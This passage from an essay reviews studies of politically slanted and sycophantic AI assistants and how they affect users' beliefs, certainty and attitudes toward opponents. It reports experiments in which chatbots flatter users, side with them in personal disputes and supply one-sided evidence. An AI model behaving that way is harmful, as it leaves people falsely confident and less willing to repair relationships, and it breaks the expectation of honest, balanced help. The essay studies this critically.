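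Republicans who turned to Grok because it was supposed to be on their side, though, would often have seen it rate posts by other Republicans inaccurate. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which model had written a check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. So people were reacting partly to the name and what they associate with it. The bots in He, Horne and Nevo's study had no famous name, which may be one reason their politics mattered so little.

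### Preferences when nobody names the model

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford studied how Americans rate models' political answers, and their results seem to suggest the opposite about what people want. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the full study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

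One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. According to Harrison, people saw this answer as left-leaning. A Google model that researchers had told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and described the states as still divided.

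Free Systems reports that Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher in quality than members of the other party did, but both groups preferred unslanted answers by a wide margin. On this evidence, Joan would prefer a balanced answer about medical transition to one that took her side.

This comparison relies on participants to decide which answers were slanted, and they may mistake agreement for neutrality. If an answer says that a teenager can't consent to losing her fertility, Joan may like it because she agrees with it, and mark it as unslanted because she regards it as common sense. But many Democrats recognized a left lean in answers that presumably suited them, so people don't always make this mistake. The researchers also instructed some models to answer neutrally, so that the difference between answers didn't depend only on the reader's opinion.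 People judged those answers less biased and better.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that the neutral versions also made Republicans modestly more willing to use the model in future. Republicans had perceived the most left-wing slant to begin with, so the neutral answers were also closer to their own views. This result doesn't show whether liberals would give up a left-leaning assistant for a neutral one, which would settle whether people prefer neutrality to shared values.

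### Why people may choose differently from how they rate

These studies measured different decisions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants judged answers they had already read, while He, Horne and Nevo's had to pick a bot before seeing any of its answers, based only on a list of outlets. Someone who would enjoy a fair-minded answer from either bot might still expect fairness only from the one that draws on the newspapers she reads. People often choose real assistants this way at first, subscribing because of the brand and finding out later what the assistant says.

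Grok is an example of the gap between an assistant's brand and its answers. Free Systems reports that in a round of the Westwood study from late summer 2025, people rated Grok's answers the most left-slanted of the major models. In the same months, Republicans on X used Grok more than Democrats did. The version on X may have answered differently from the version in the study, but someone choosing by brand alone would have made the opposite choice from someone choosing by the answers alone.

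The survey setting may also make participants seem fairer than they are. Most people think of themselves as fair, and it is easy to give a balanced answer five stars when they don't have to live with it. Over months of use, a person might tire of hearing the other side's arguments every time she raises the subject, particularly as people tend to like chatbots that flatter them. But a year with a one-sided assistant could also make her suspicious of it. The survey can't detect either effect, because participants rate single answers from models they will never use again.

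The kind of question also matters. The Westwood study covered public controversies such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, on which a voter might reasonably want to hear both sides. But if Joan's own daughter asks for puberty blockers and Joan wants help with what to say at dinner, she might find a survey of both positions useless and prefer an assistant that starts from her beliefs. A devout person asking how to forgive her brother might react the same way. Neither the fact-checking studies nor the ratings of political answers tested this kind of advice, which is probably where a value-branded assistant would be most useful.

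### Age, habit and price

If people chose assistants largely by their values, the market should already show some sign of it. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which of seven chatbots they ever used. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the totals, and *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center) breaks them down by age. The figures are percentages of all adults in each group, including those who use no chatbot.

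| Assistant | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 44 | 61 | 19 |
| Gemini | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Copilot | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Grok | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Character.ai | 3 | 7 | 1 |

Grok is the only one of the seven assistants with a strong political brand, and 8 percent of adults use it. Two of the assistants with more users, Copilot and Meta AI, come built into products people already have, such as Windows and WhatsApp, so some of their users may hardly have chosen them.

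Gottfried and colleagues don't break down chatbot use by both party and brand, reporting only that 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats use chatbots in general. But their data limit how many Republicans could be using Grok. Republicans and people who lean Republican were 45 percent of the sample. If all of the 8 percent who use Grok were in that group, about 18 percent of Republicans would use it (8 ÷ 0.45), little more than a third of those who use any chatbot. The real share must be lower, because some Grok users are Democrats. So more than two years after Grok's launch, most Republicans who used a chatbot had not taken up the best-known one aimed at them.

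That could mean they don't care much about an assistant's politics, or that they do care but don't think Grok is good enough at other things. In the previous section's example of two assistants on a line, people with strong values would show this same pattern if the quality gap were wide enough. Usage shares alone can't separate the two explanations.

Asking people directly why they chose an assistant provides limited evidence. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users in late 2025, recruited mostly through Reddit technology forums and professional networks. More than a quarter of the respondents with complete details were software developers, and four-fifths used AI chat nearly every day. Participants rated the importance of nine reasons for adopting each assistant from 1 to 5. The highest-rated reason was interface design for ChatGPT (4.06), suitability for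 work tasks for Claude (3.84), with answer quality just behind, and a recommendation from someone else for DeepSeek (4.02).

Grok users were the exception, giving their highest rating, 3.69, to its policy on censorship and content. But the survey included only 26 of them, and people can want fewer restrictions without wanting conservative answers. A novelist who wants to write a violent scene and a voter who wants blunt talk about immigration could both give that reason. The survey had no item for political or religious outlook, so a respondent who chose an assistant for its Christian values would have had to record that under another category.

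Habit seems to matter a great deal. Of the 139 ChatGPT users who rated it, 100 had started with ChatGPT, and they gave it an average satisfaction of 4.16 out of 5. The 39 who had tried another assistant first gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people grow attached to the first assistant they use. Some of the difference may come from who is still in each group. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it have probably left, while people who started elsewhere may keep it only as a backup. If attachment is the cause, Joan's assistant will often be the one her employer or her son showed her, whatever views it expresses on medical transition.

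Price also has some influence. Among 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 43.5 percent said they would keep their plan if its price rose by a quarter, and 20.3 percent, or 14 people, said they would move to a competitor. These are guesses about their own behaviour. But about half of the ChatGPT users and more than three-quarters of the Grok users paid nothing. A small company with a distinctive outlook would have to persuade such people to pay for something they now get free.

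### Leaving ChatGPT over the Pentagon

In early 2026, many people changed assistants for political reasons. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on February 27 OpenAI announced a deal to replace it. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the contract's value at up to $200 million.

Users reacted immediately. Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent that Saturday from the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775 percent and that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country. eWeek's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in US App Store Amid Pentagon AI Dispute* describes users posting screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions and a Reddit post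 urging people to "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT," which drew tens of thousands of upvotes.

Percentages like these can make a small movement look large. A rise of 295 percent means almost four times as many uninstalls, so if one user in 10,000 deleted the app on an ordinary day, about four in 10,000 did so that Saturday. The increase lasted at least several days, with uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 averaging about three times the previous month's level. But ChatGPT was approaching a billion users, and people who downloaded Claude could keep ChatGPT. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Similarweb put Claude's weekly American downloads at about 20 times their January level but warned that politics might not be the only cause. Pew's survey ended four days before the deal, so its 6 percent figure for Claude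 predates these changes.

The boycott shows that leaving an assistant is easy and that moral objections can make people switch quickly. It doesn't show that people want an assistant that agrees with them, because the users who left objected to what the company had done, not to ChatGPT's answers. Its answers about abortion or medical transition were presumably the same on Saturday as on Thursday.

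People who choose an assistant for its company's conduct don't necessarily get one that shares their political slant. In the Washington Post's test a few months later, Claude gave purely left-leaning answers much less often than OpenAI's model did. A progressive who moved to Claude in protest may therefore have ended up with an assistant that gives her more of the other side's views. Some of the praise for Anthropic also came from outside the left. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a senior fellow at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute who applauded the company for standing up to the government.

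There is much less evidence that people switch assistants because of their moral answers. Conservatives complained in 2025 when Grok recommended Democrats, but their screenshots don't show that they stopped using it. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 26 of 170 comments about frustrations concerned censorship, such as refusals of creative requests, and most of those were about ChatGPT and Claude. Six Grok users said they had switched to it as their main assistant, five of them from ChatGPT. Six people are too few to link these switches to censorship, and hallucination, in which a model makes up facts or citations, bothered more respondents than censorship did.

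The second premise is therefore plausible for some people but doubtful as a general rule. When Americans have to pick between two openly partisan sources, most pick their own side's, and conservatives do so even when most other people prefer the alternative. But when they judge unlabelled answers, they like neutral ones best, and most Republican chatbot users haven't moved to Grok. A committed minority would probably choose assistants by their values, while most people would stay with a general one that they found useful and not too irritating. The separate moral camps would then be smaller than feared, although their members might be the people who most influence everyone else's politics.

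### Asking somebody else

Even if Joan chooses a conservative assistant, the third premise holds only if she uses almost no other. Many people already use several. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82.4 percent of the 170 active users who gave complete information had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 52.9 percent had used three or more. These users were enthusiasts from technology forums, and the general public probably tries fewer assistants.

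Pew's representative sample allows a rough check. The percentages of adults who use each of its seven brands add up to 116, so the average adult uses 1.16 of them. Since 49 percent of adults use any chatbot, the average user has about 2.4 (116 ÷ 49). A few people who use six or seven would raise this average, so it doesn't show how many use only one, but it suggests that using more than one assistant is common outside technology forums too.

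People who use two assistants may ask them about different things. Joan might use ChatGPT for spreadsheets because her office pays for it, and ask only her conservative assistant about medical transition. A survey would count her as a user of two assistants, even though she consults only one on the moral question. The surveys covered which products people use and for what general purposes, but not whether they take the same moral question to a second assistant.

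Multi-homing may also be temporary. Claude users who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, which Awan and colleagues read as a sign that some were still looking for a better one. The sample included only 45 Claude users, and the pattern wasn't clear for ChatGPT or Gemini. But if people stop looking once they find an assistant they like, a market with more kinds of moral outlook could reduce multi-homing by making such an assistant easier to find.

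Other sources are harder for Joan to avoid. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. If Joan looks up a clinic's address or the name of a drug, she may get an account from a model that she didn't choose and whose values nobody advertised to her. Only 13 percent of adults said they used chatbots to get news, so for most people an assistant at most supplemented television, websites and conversation. Hall and his colleagues estimated that only one American in five had asked ChatGPT about politics.

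Political questions also tend to be practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that people often use AI to get political information or work on documents, and less often to express their views. Someone who wants to know when a bill takes effect has less reason to seek out a like-minded assistant than someone who is angry about the bill and wants agreement. Practical questions also give an assistant fewer chances to become a person's main moral adviser. The paper warns that the users of one product can't be taken to represent all AI users, so people who chose an assistant for its politics may use it differently.

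The most worrying evidence for the third premise comes from X, where Grok may be replacing Community Notes, a system designed to bring opposing sides together. Volunteers write notes correcting posts, and X normally publishes a note only when people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared activity on Community Notes after Grok's arrival with the trend of the previous three months. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that trend. Renault, Mosleh and Rand saw a similar decline but said their data couldn't show that Grok had caused it, and other changes at X in the same period could have contributed. If Grok was the cause, users replaced corrections that required agreement between opposing sides with faster ones from a single company.

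## What talking with a like-minded assistant does to a person's views

The fourth premise is that if Joan chooses the conservative assistant and rarely asks anyone else about medical transition, talking with it will harden her views or cut her off from opposing ones. Several teams have tested how chatbots that agree with people affect their views, and the results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measured different things. In some experiments people became more certain and more extreme, while in another, with 1,500 participants, they moved away from their initial choice.

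### Position, extremity, certainty and feeling

Views on medical transition for people under 18 can be placed on a scale where 0 means the law should leave the decision entirely to families and doctors, and 100 means the law should ban it for all of them. Joan's position is her place on the scale, say 75. Her extremity is her distance from the midpoint, in this case 25. If she moves to 90, both change. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 has changed sides without becoming more extreme.

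Certainty is how sure she is. She could stay at 75 for years while going from fairly sure to completely sure. The fourth outcome is how she feels about Pete and people like him. Political scientists usually ask people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and they call the gap between the two ratings affective polarization.

These outcomes aren't equally bad. Becoming more extreme isn't a mistake in itself, since an extreme position may be correct, but becoming more certain without learning anything is a mistake even if the view is correct. Dislike of opponents matters most for an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, because people seldom trust those they despise.

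### Bots that took a side

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two experiments, with 272 participants in all, that compared ordinary web search with search through a chatbot. People who used the chatbot asked more one-sided questions, and a chatbot that voiced their own opinion made this worse. So the way Joan asks questions may narrow what she hears before her assistant has slanted anything.

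*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured changes in participants' positions. The researchers gave 299 Americans, split about evenly between Republicans and Democrats, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. In one task, participants sent it between three and twenty messages about fairly obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. In another, participants played a mayor dividing money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans.

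The politically slanted bots mostly moved people towards their own slant, including people from the other party. Democrats who discussed a conservative idea with the conservative bot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in favour of the idea, compared with Democrats who used the neutral bot. But Republicans who discussed the same ideas with the conservative bot didn't shift measurably further than Republicans who used the neutral one.

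Fisher and colleagues suspect that the effect is missing because these Republicans already agreed with the bot, and someone who starts at six on a seven-point scale can rise by only one. The result may therefore be less reassuring than it looks for Joan, who is also a conservative with a conservative bot. Their other results support this explanation. On topics that liberals usually favour, such as multifamily housing, the conservative bot turned Republicans against the policy about as strongly as it turned Democrats. It also changed how Republicans divided the mayor's budget. A like-minded assistant can therefore shift its users' views when they don't already strongly agree with it, which for Joan probably means on prison sentences more than on medical transition. Noticing the bias didn't protect people, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

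Fisher and colleagues had instructed their bots to take a side. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested how much that instruction matters. They had voters discuss a policy issue with a model that either argued one side on instruction or talked as it normally would. The instructed model shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points. The uninstructed model had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect that the team had decided in advance would be meaningful. A slight lean in an ordinary assistant may therefore persuade hardly anyone, but a company selling an assistant with an outlook can instruct it to argue for that outlook.

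### How agreement makes people surer

An assistant can affect someone's views simply by agreeing with them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic bots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable bots, which challenged people's beliefs, had the opposite effect on both. People preferred the sycophantic bots and chose them when they could. After talking with them, people also rated their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's.

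Participants considered the sycophantic bots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This strengthens an earlier doubt about surveys in which people say they prefer neutral answers, since some respondents may count answers they agree with as neutral. It also means that if Joan tried both her own assistant and Pete's, she would probably notice the slant only in Pete's.

Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts and validation. The one-sided facts changed how extreme and certain people's views were, while the validation caused their enjoyment. An assistant's maker could therefore keep its warm, approving manner and add facts from the other side, and customers might like it about as much. PsyPost cautions that peer review could still change the paper.

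*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains why one-sided facts would mislead even a perfectly reasonable person. A user forms a hunch from some initial evidence and tells the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot then supplies examples of the kind that would be common if the hunch were true, whereas an unbiased one ignores the hunch and supplies examples from the world as it is. A user who doesn't know that the examples were chosen to fit her hunch counts each one as new evidence.

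An invented example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose regret after treatment is either common or rare. If it is common, 60 percent of patients' stories mention regret, and if it is rare, 40 percent do. Joan thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is common, so her odds are 1.5 to 1. Each story of regret multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each story without regret divides them by 1.5. Her assistant gives her 20 stories in the proportion that fits her hunch, 12 with regret and 8 without. Her new odds are

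1.5 × 1.5¹² ÷ 1.5⁸ = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1,

which is a probability of about 88 percent. Pete starts out 60 percent sure that regret is rare, gets the opposite mix, and ends up 88 percent sure of that. Both have reasoned correctly from what they were given, every story may be true, and neither has learned anything about how common regret is.

In a related result, Batista and Griffiths prove that individual beliefs can shift while a group's average belief stays the same. Suppose 100 people all think there is a 60 percent chance that regret is common. If about 60 of them tell the chatbot that it is common and 40 that it is rare, each person tends to grow surer of what they said, but the average belief stays at 60 percent. A survey that reported only the average would miss the effect.

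One study had 557 people play a guessing game that took about five minutes. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and estimated how likely the guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence, and the process was repeated for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" couldn't tell from 8-10-12 that the guess was wrong, because that sequence fits both the guess and the rule, but could tell from 2-8-14, which fits only the rule.

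About 29.5 percent of participants found the rule when the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, compared with 5.9 percent when GPT-5.1 ran the game without special instructions. Confidence in the GPT-5.1 group rose about as much as it did with bots instructed to confirm or flatter. This suggests that an ordinary assistant can produce false confidence without being told to. Still, 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation of 2-4-6, so the model might have offered it whatever the participant had guessed.

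Joan can test her moral principle against cases in a similar way, though it has no hidden rule behind it. If her assistant supports her view of consent with the examples of tattoos and cosmetic surgery, which also seem wrong for a 15-year-old, she grows more confident. The cancer treatment that causes infertility would make her think again, but a sycophantic assistant is less likely to bring it up.

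### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Most of these experiments concern politics, but in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether people think they behaved badly towards someone they know, a question closer to everyday morality. They first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

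Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect of such answers. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The sycophantic version of the model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do.

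People who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 5.2 instead of 4.1 on a seven-point scale of how far they were "in the right". Their willingness to apologize, change their behaviour or otherwise repair things was about half a point lower, a drop of 10 percent. In the imagined disputes, the effect was up to twice as large on people's belief that they were right and nearly three times as large on their willingness to repair things, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

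Neither result changed when the reply had a warm, human-like style or when participants were told it came from a person. But people who thought the adviser was objective were more affected. The reason may be that the sycophantic model's answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier version of the paper.

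Sharing someone's values is different from sycophancy, however. On medical transition, a sycophantic assistant and a sincerely conservative one would both agree with Joan. If she quarrelled with her sister, the sycophantic one would probably tell her she was right, while a sincerely Christian one might tell her to forgive and apologize first. If Joan began to doubt her view on transition, the sycophantic assistant would go along with her, whereas the conservative one might argue her back into it. Cheng and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against assistants that flatter their users, and an assistant with definite moral standards could flatter them less than a general one, if its makers accept that customers will sometimes dislike what it tells them.

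### Three weeks of personal advice

Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic answers with answers that didn't take the user's side. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In their longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those assigned an AI talked with it about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits every other day for three weeks.

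People who talked with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their perspectives than people who talked with the challenging one, but no more certain than those who talked with the neutral one. Their certainty didn't grow over the three weeks, and their intellectual humility was no different from the neutral group's. In a separate experiment, 1,099 people had one conversation with an AI about a conflict. Those who talked with a sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's side, than those who talked with a neutral one.

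The sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They rated these interactions 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew, which explained part of the drop in satisfaction. By the end of the study, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

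For Joan, this could matter more than a small change in certainty. Her sister, her colleagues and perhaps Pete are the people most likely to tell her she is wrong. If talking to them starts to feel like hard work, she may stop raising difficult subjects with them without deciding to. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such withdrawal in three weeks, and the drop in satisfaction was small. They did find that when 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to.

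### Sycophantic advice that changed people's choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 settings in economics and the social sciences and compared their choices with their initial leanings. AI advice moved people away from those leanings on average, which most of the experts they surveyed had failed to predict. The shift occurred in moral and non-moral tasks, in simple and complex ones, and in tasks with and without an objectively correct answer.

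The advice was sycophantic by Conlon and Schwardmann's measures. It gave more reasons for what the person already leaned towards, and it used flattering language. They conclude that the advice was informative enough to outweigh the sycophancy. When they made the model more sycophantic, people still moved away from their leanings on average, but by less.

Slanted advice can have this effect when most of the reasons that are new to the person go against her view. Suppose Joan's assistant gives her six reasons for restricting treatment, which she supports, and three against. She had already thought of five of the six, but only one of the three. She has learned one new reason for her view and two against it, so she may well become less sure, even though most of the reasons in the answer supported her. This can't happen if a company removes the opposing reasons to please its customers.

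Conlon and Schwardmann also found less reason to fear that the market will favor sycophantic or polarizing assistants. Their participants didn't prefer more sycophantic advice or seek advice more in the tasks where it was more polarizing, and leading models weren't becoming more sycophantic over time. People who often used AI outside the experiment moved further from their initial leanings than others did. Rathje's and Ibrahim's teams, by contrast, both found that people preferred agreeable bots. Someone making a decision may care more about useful information than someone defending a political opinion or describing a painful week.

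### Chatbots that pull people towards the centre

In March 2026, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots could reverse some of the harm done by social media. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he used 61 topics from a large American election survey and had the main chatbots discuss them with simulated users. Half of these users had political views based on those of real Americans, while the chatbots had no information about the other half. Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All of the chatbots drew users with extreme views on either side towards the middle, even when they had information about the user's politics.

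An article in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. Using simulated users is an obvious weakness. A language model playing a committed conservative has no friends who would be surprised if it changed its mind, and it may be persuaded by a good argument more easily than a person would.

Even if the result holds for people, it depends on the chatbots' own positions. Suppose that every assistant moves its users a tenth of the way towards its own position on a line from 0 (most progressive) to 1 (most conservative). An assistant at 0.4 moves a user at 0.1 to 0.13 and a user at 0.9 to 0.85, so both end up closer to the middle. But if Joan is at 0.8 and her assistant is at 0.95, she moves to 0.815, further from the middle. Burn-Murdoch's finding is therefore good news about the big general assistants, but about a value-branded assistant only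 if it is less extreme than its customers. The earlier example of two assistants on a line suggested that small makers with weak models may have to take extreme positions to survive.

### More partisan comments with fewer insults

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of nearly 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. It compares the months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier, and measures slant with the phrase-counting method that Gentzkow and Shapiro used for newspapers.

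After the launch, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The shift was large enough to move the median author on either side into that side's most extreme 30 percent. But the comments also became less toxic, by about enough to move the median comment into the least toxic fifth. The partisan shift was concentrated among people who commented less often, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI help.

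Wang and colleagues attribute both changes to how language models write. Comments that seemed to be written with AI help tended to echo the view of the post they answered, and most people answer posts from their own side. The models also write politely. Joan's comments might therefore become both more conservative and less rude, so softer feelings towards opponents could coexist with more extreme opinions.

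But the study measures what people posted, not what they believed or felt. If Joan asks ChatGPT to improve a comment, the comment may come out more partisan and more polite than she is. Wang and colleagues also couldn't observe who used ChatGPT, so they relied on detection software. It gave the average comment a 28.6 percent probability of human authorship, even though most of the study period was before ChatGPT's launch, so it clearly misjudged many comments. The shift is also surprisingly large for a product that was at most three months old. Wang and colleagues ran several checks to rule out the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on Reddit, but something else about that winter may still have contributed.

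### A bot from one party with the views of the other

A conservative assistant usually both belongs to Joan's side and agrees with her. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) separates these two features. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. GPT-4.1 then talked with each of them for up to four exchanges. It presented itself as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

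The table compares each kind of bot with a bot from the participant's own party that agreed with them, which is the closest to a like-minded assistant. The warmth gap is how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, and it averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Satisfaction and willingness to talk politics again with people like the bot are on five-point scales.

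| Kind of bot | Warmth gap | Satisfaction | Willingness to talk again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Kim and colleagues found that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank more when a bot from the other party agreed with them than when a bot from their own party disagreed. Agreement from the other party's bot made people feel 4.3 points warmer towards that party and think its supporters were much closer to them on the issue. Disagreement from their own party's bot shrank the gap mainly by making people feel less warmly towards their own party. Among Republicans, only the agreeing bot from the other party had a clear effect.

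The result for the disagreeing bot from the other party is less reliable, because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly recognized the bot's stance. The comparison also has no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether talking with an agreeable bot from one's own party makes people dislike opponents more than before.

None of the bots measurably changed people's own positions. Participants were rating their agreement with a statement they had written themselves, so an agreeing bot couldn't have pushed most of them much further. But a disagreeing bot could have made them more moderate and didn't. This is hard to reconcile with Rathje and colleagues' finding that disagreeable bots made people's views less extreme. Kim and colleagues let participants choose an issue that mattered to them, which may have made their opinions harder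 to change.

Kim and colleagues note that a two-point change in the warmth gap equals about three years of growth in hostility between Americans of different parties. By that standard the largest effect was remarkable for such a short chat, but it didn't last. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between groups had gone. People who had talked with a disagreeing bot from their own party still thought they were further from their party on the issue, but their feelings towards the two parties no longer differed measurably from those of the other groups.

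If these results apply to branded assistants, Joan would feel warmer towards progressives after hearing Pete's assistant concede one of her points than after hearing her own assistant defend one of his. But she would have to open Pete's assistant to hear that concession. Participants were most satisfied when a bot from their own side agreed with them, so a company would most like to sell that kind of assistant.

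### Why the results differ

The comparison group probably explains a good deal of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. They compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that declined to take the user's side or told people they were in the wrong, so part of the difference may come from the candid answers making people doubt themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the sycophantic AI raised certainty compared with a challenging AI but not compared with a neutral one. Candid answers are the right comparison if Joan would otherwise have asked a frank friend. If she would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, the change is smaller, because the leading assistants already side with their users too often.

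The effect also depends on the assistant's instructions. Most of the strongest effects on political opinions came from bots that researchers had told to take a side or to agree with the user. Ordinary assistants had no detectable effect on attitudes in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, and moved people away from their leanings in Conlon and Schwardmann's. The instructed bots are a fairly good model of an assistant that a company has built to express a particular outlook, though not of ChatGPT. Actual products may express their intended outlook less consistently than the experimental bots did. Arya, for example, gave left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test.

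The guessing game doesn't fit this pattern, because in it an ordinary model raised people's confidence without being told to. The task may explain the difference. In the game, a participant needed an example that contradicted her guess, and GPT-5.1 seldom supplied one. When people ask for advice on a decision, even a flattering assistant usually lists some drawbacks, which may be new to them. He, Horne and Nevo's participants also got specific information they lacked, and they changed their trust in headlines about as much after using a bot from the other side.

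The premise is more convincing about certainty than about the other outcomes. An assistant that gives Joan only the facts and cases that suit her will probably make her surer than she ought to be, and could make her more extreme on subjects where she starts with a mild opinion. One that shares her outlook but tells her the drawbacks may not make her too sure. There is little evidence so far that agreement alone makes people dislike their opponents more, but none of these experiments used an assistant that taught people to distrust their opponents, as Limbaugh did.

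### Moral views and longer use

Only some of these results are about morality. Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge their own conduct, and some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were moral choices. Covenant marriage is partly a moral subject, and Kim and colleagues' participants could choose abortion as their topic, though more chose the economy. None of these experiments tested whether people could still explain an opponent's moral reasons after weeks with a like-minded assistant, and losing that ability would have worried Mill most.

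The exposure was also short. Most participants had one conversation, and the follow-up by Kim and colleagues shows that the effects of a single conversation can fade quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of these AI experiments, at three weeks, but their assistant kept no information from one conversation to the next, whereas many real assistants do. Participants also discussed a range of personal problems instead of returning to one contested opinion. The Facebook experiment ran longer, but it reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it.

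Joan may use her assistant for years. If each conversation makes her a little surer and the effect fades within a month, her certainty will level off once the fading cancels the gains, and a person who asks about medical transition twice a year will hardly change. If some of the effect lasts, it will accumulate. To find out which happens, researchers would have to assign people to like-minded and neutral assistants for many months and ask them now and then to write out the other side's case.

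## How one assistant can adapt to each user's politics, and open choice as an alternative

Joan and Pete could end up with like-minded assistants even if they both use ChatGPT. If one product learns what each of them thinks and adapts its answers to match, the worry no longer depends on its first two premises, that companies sell assistants with different outlooks and that people choose among them.

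### How an assistant learns what its user thinks

Users often tell the assistant their politics. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours one evening in September 2026 going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes for Republicans, except those in the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigrants and refugees. ChatGPT answered that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. That is what he asked for, and a well-informed friend would do much the same. But Rafael Batista, who worked with Griffiths on how selected examples make people more certain, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out things that reinforce a voter's existing leanings.

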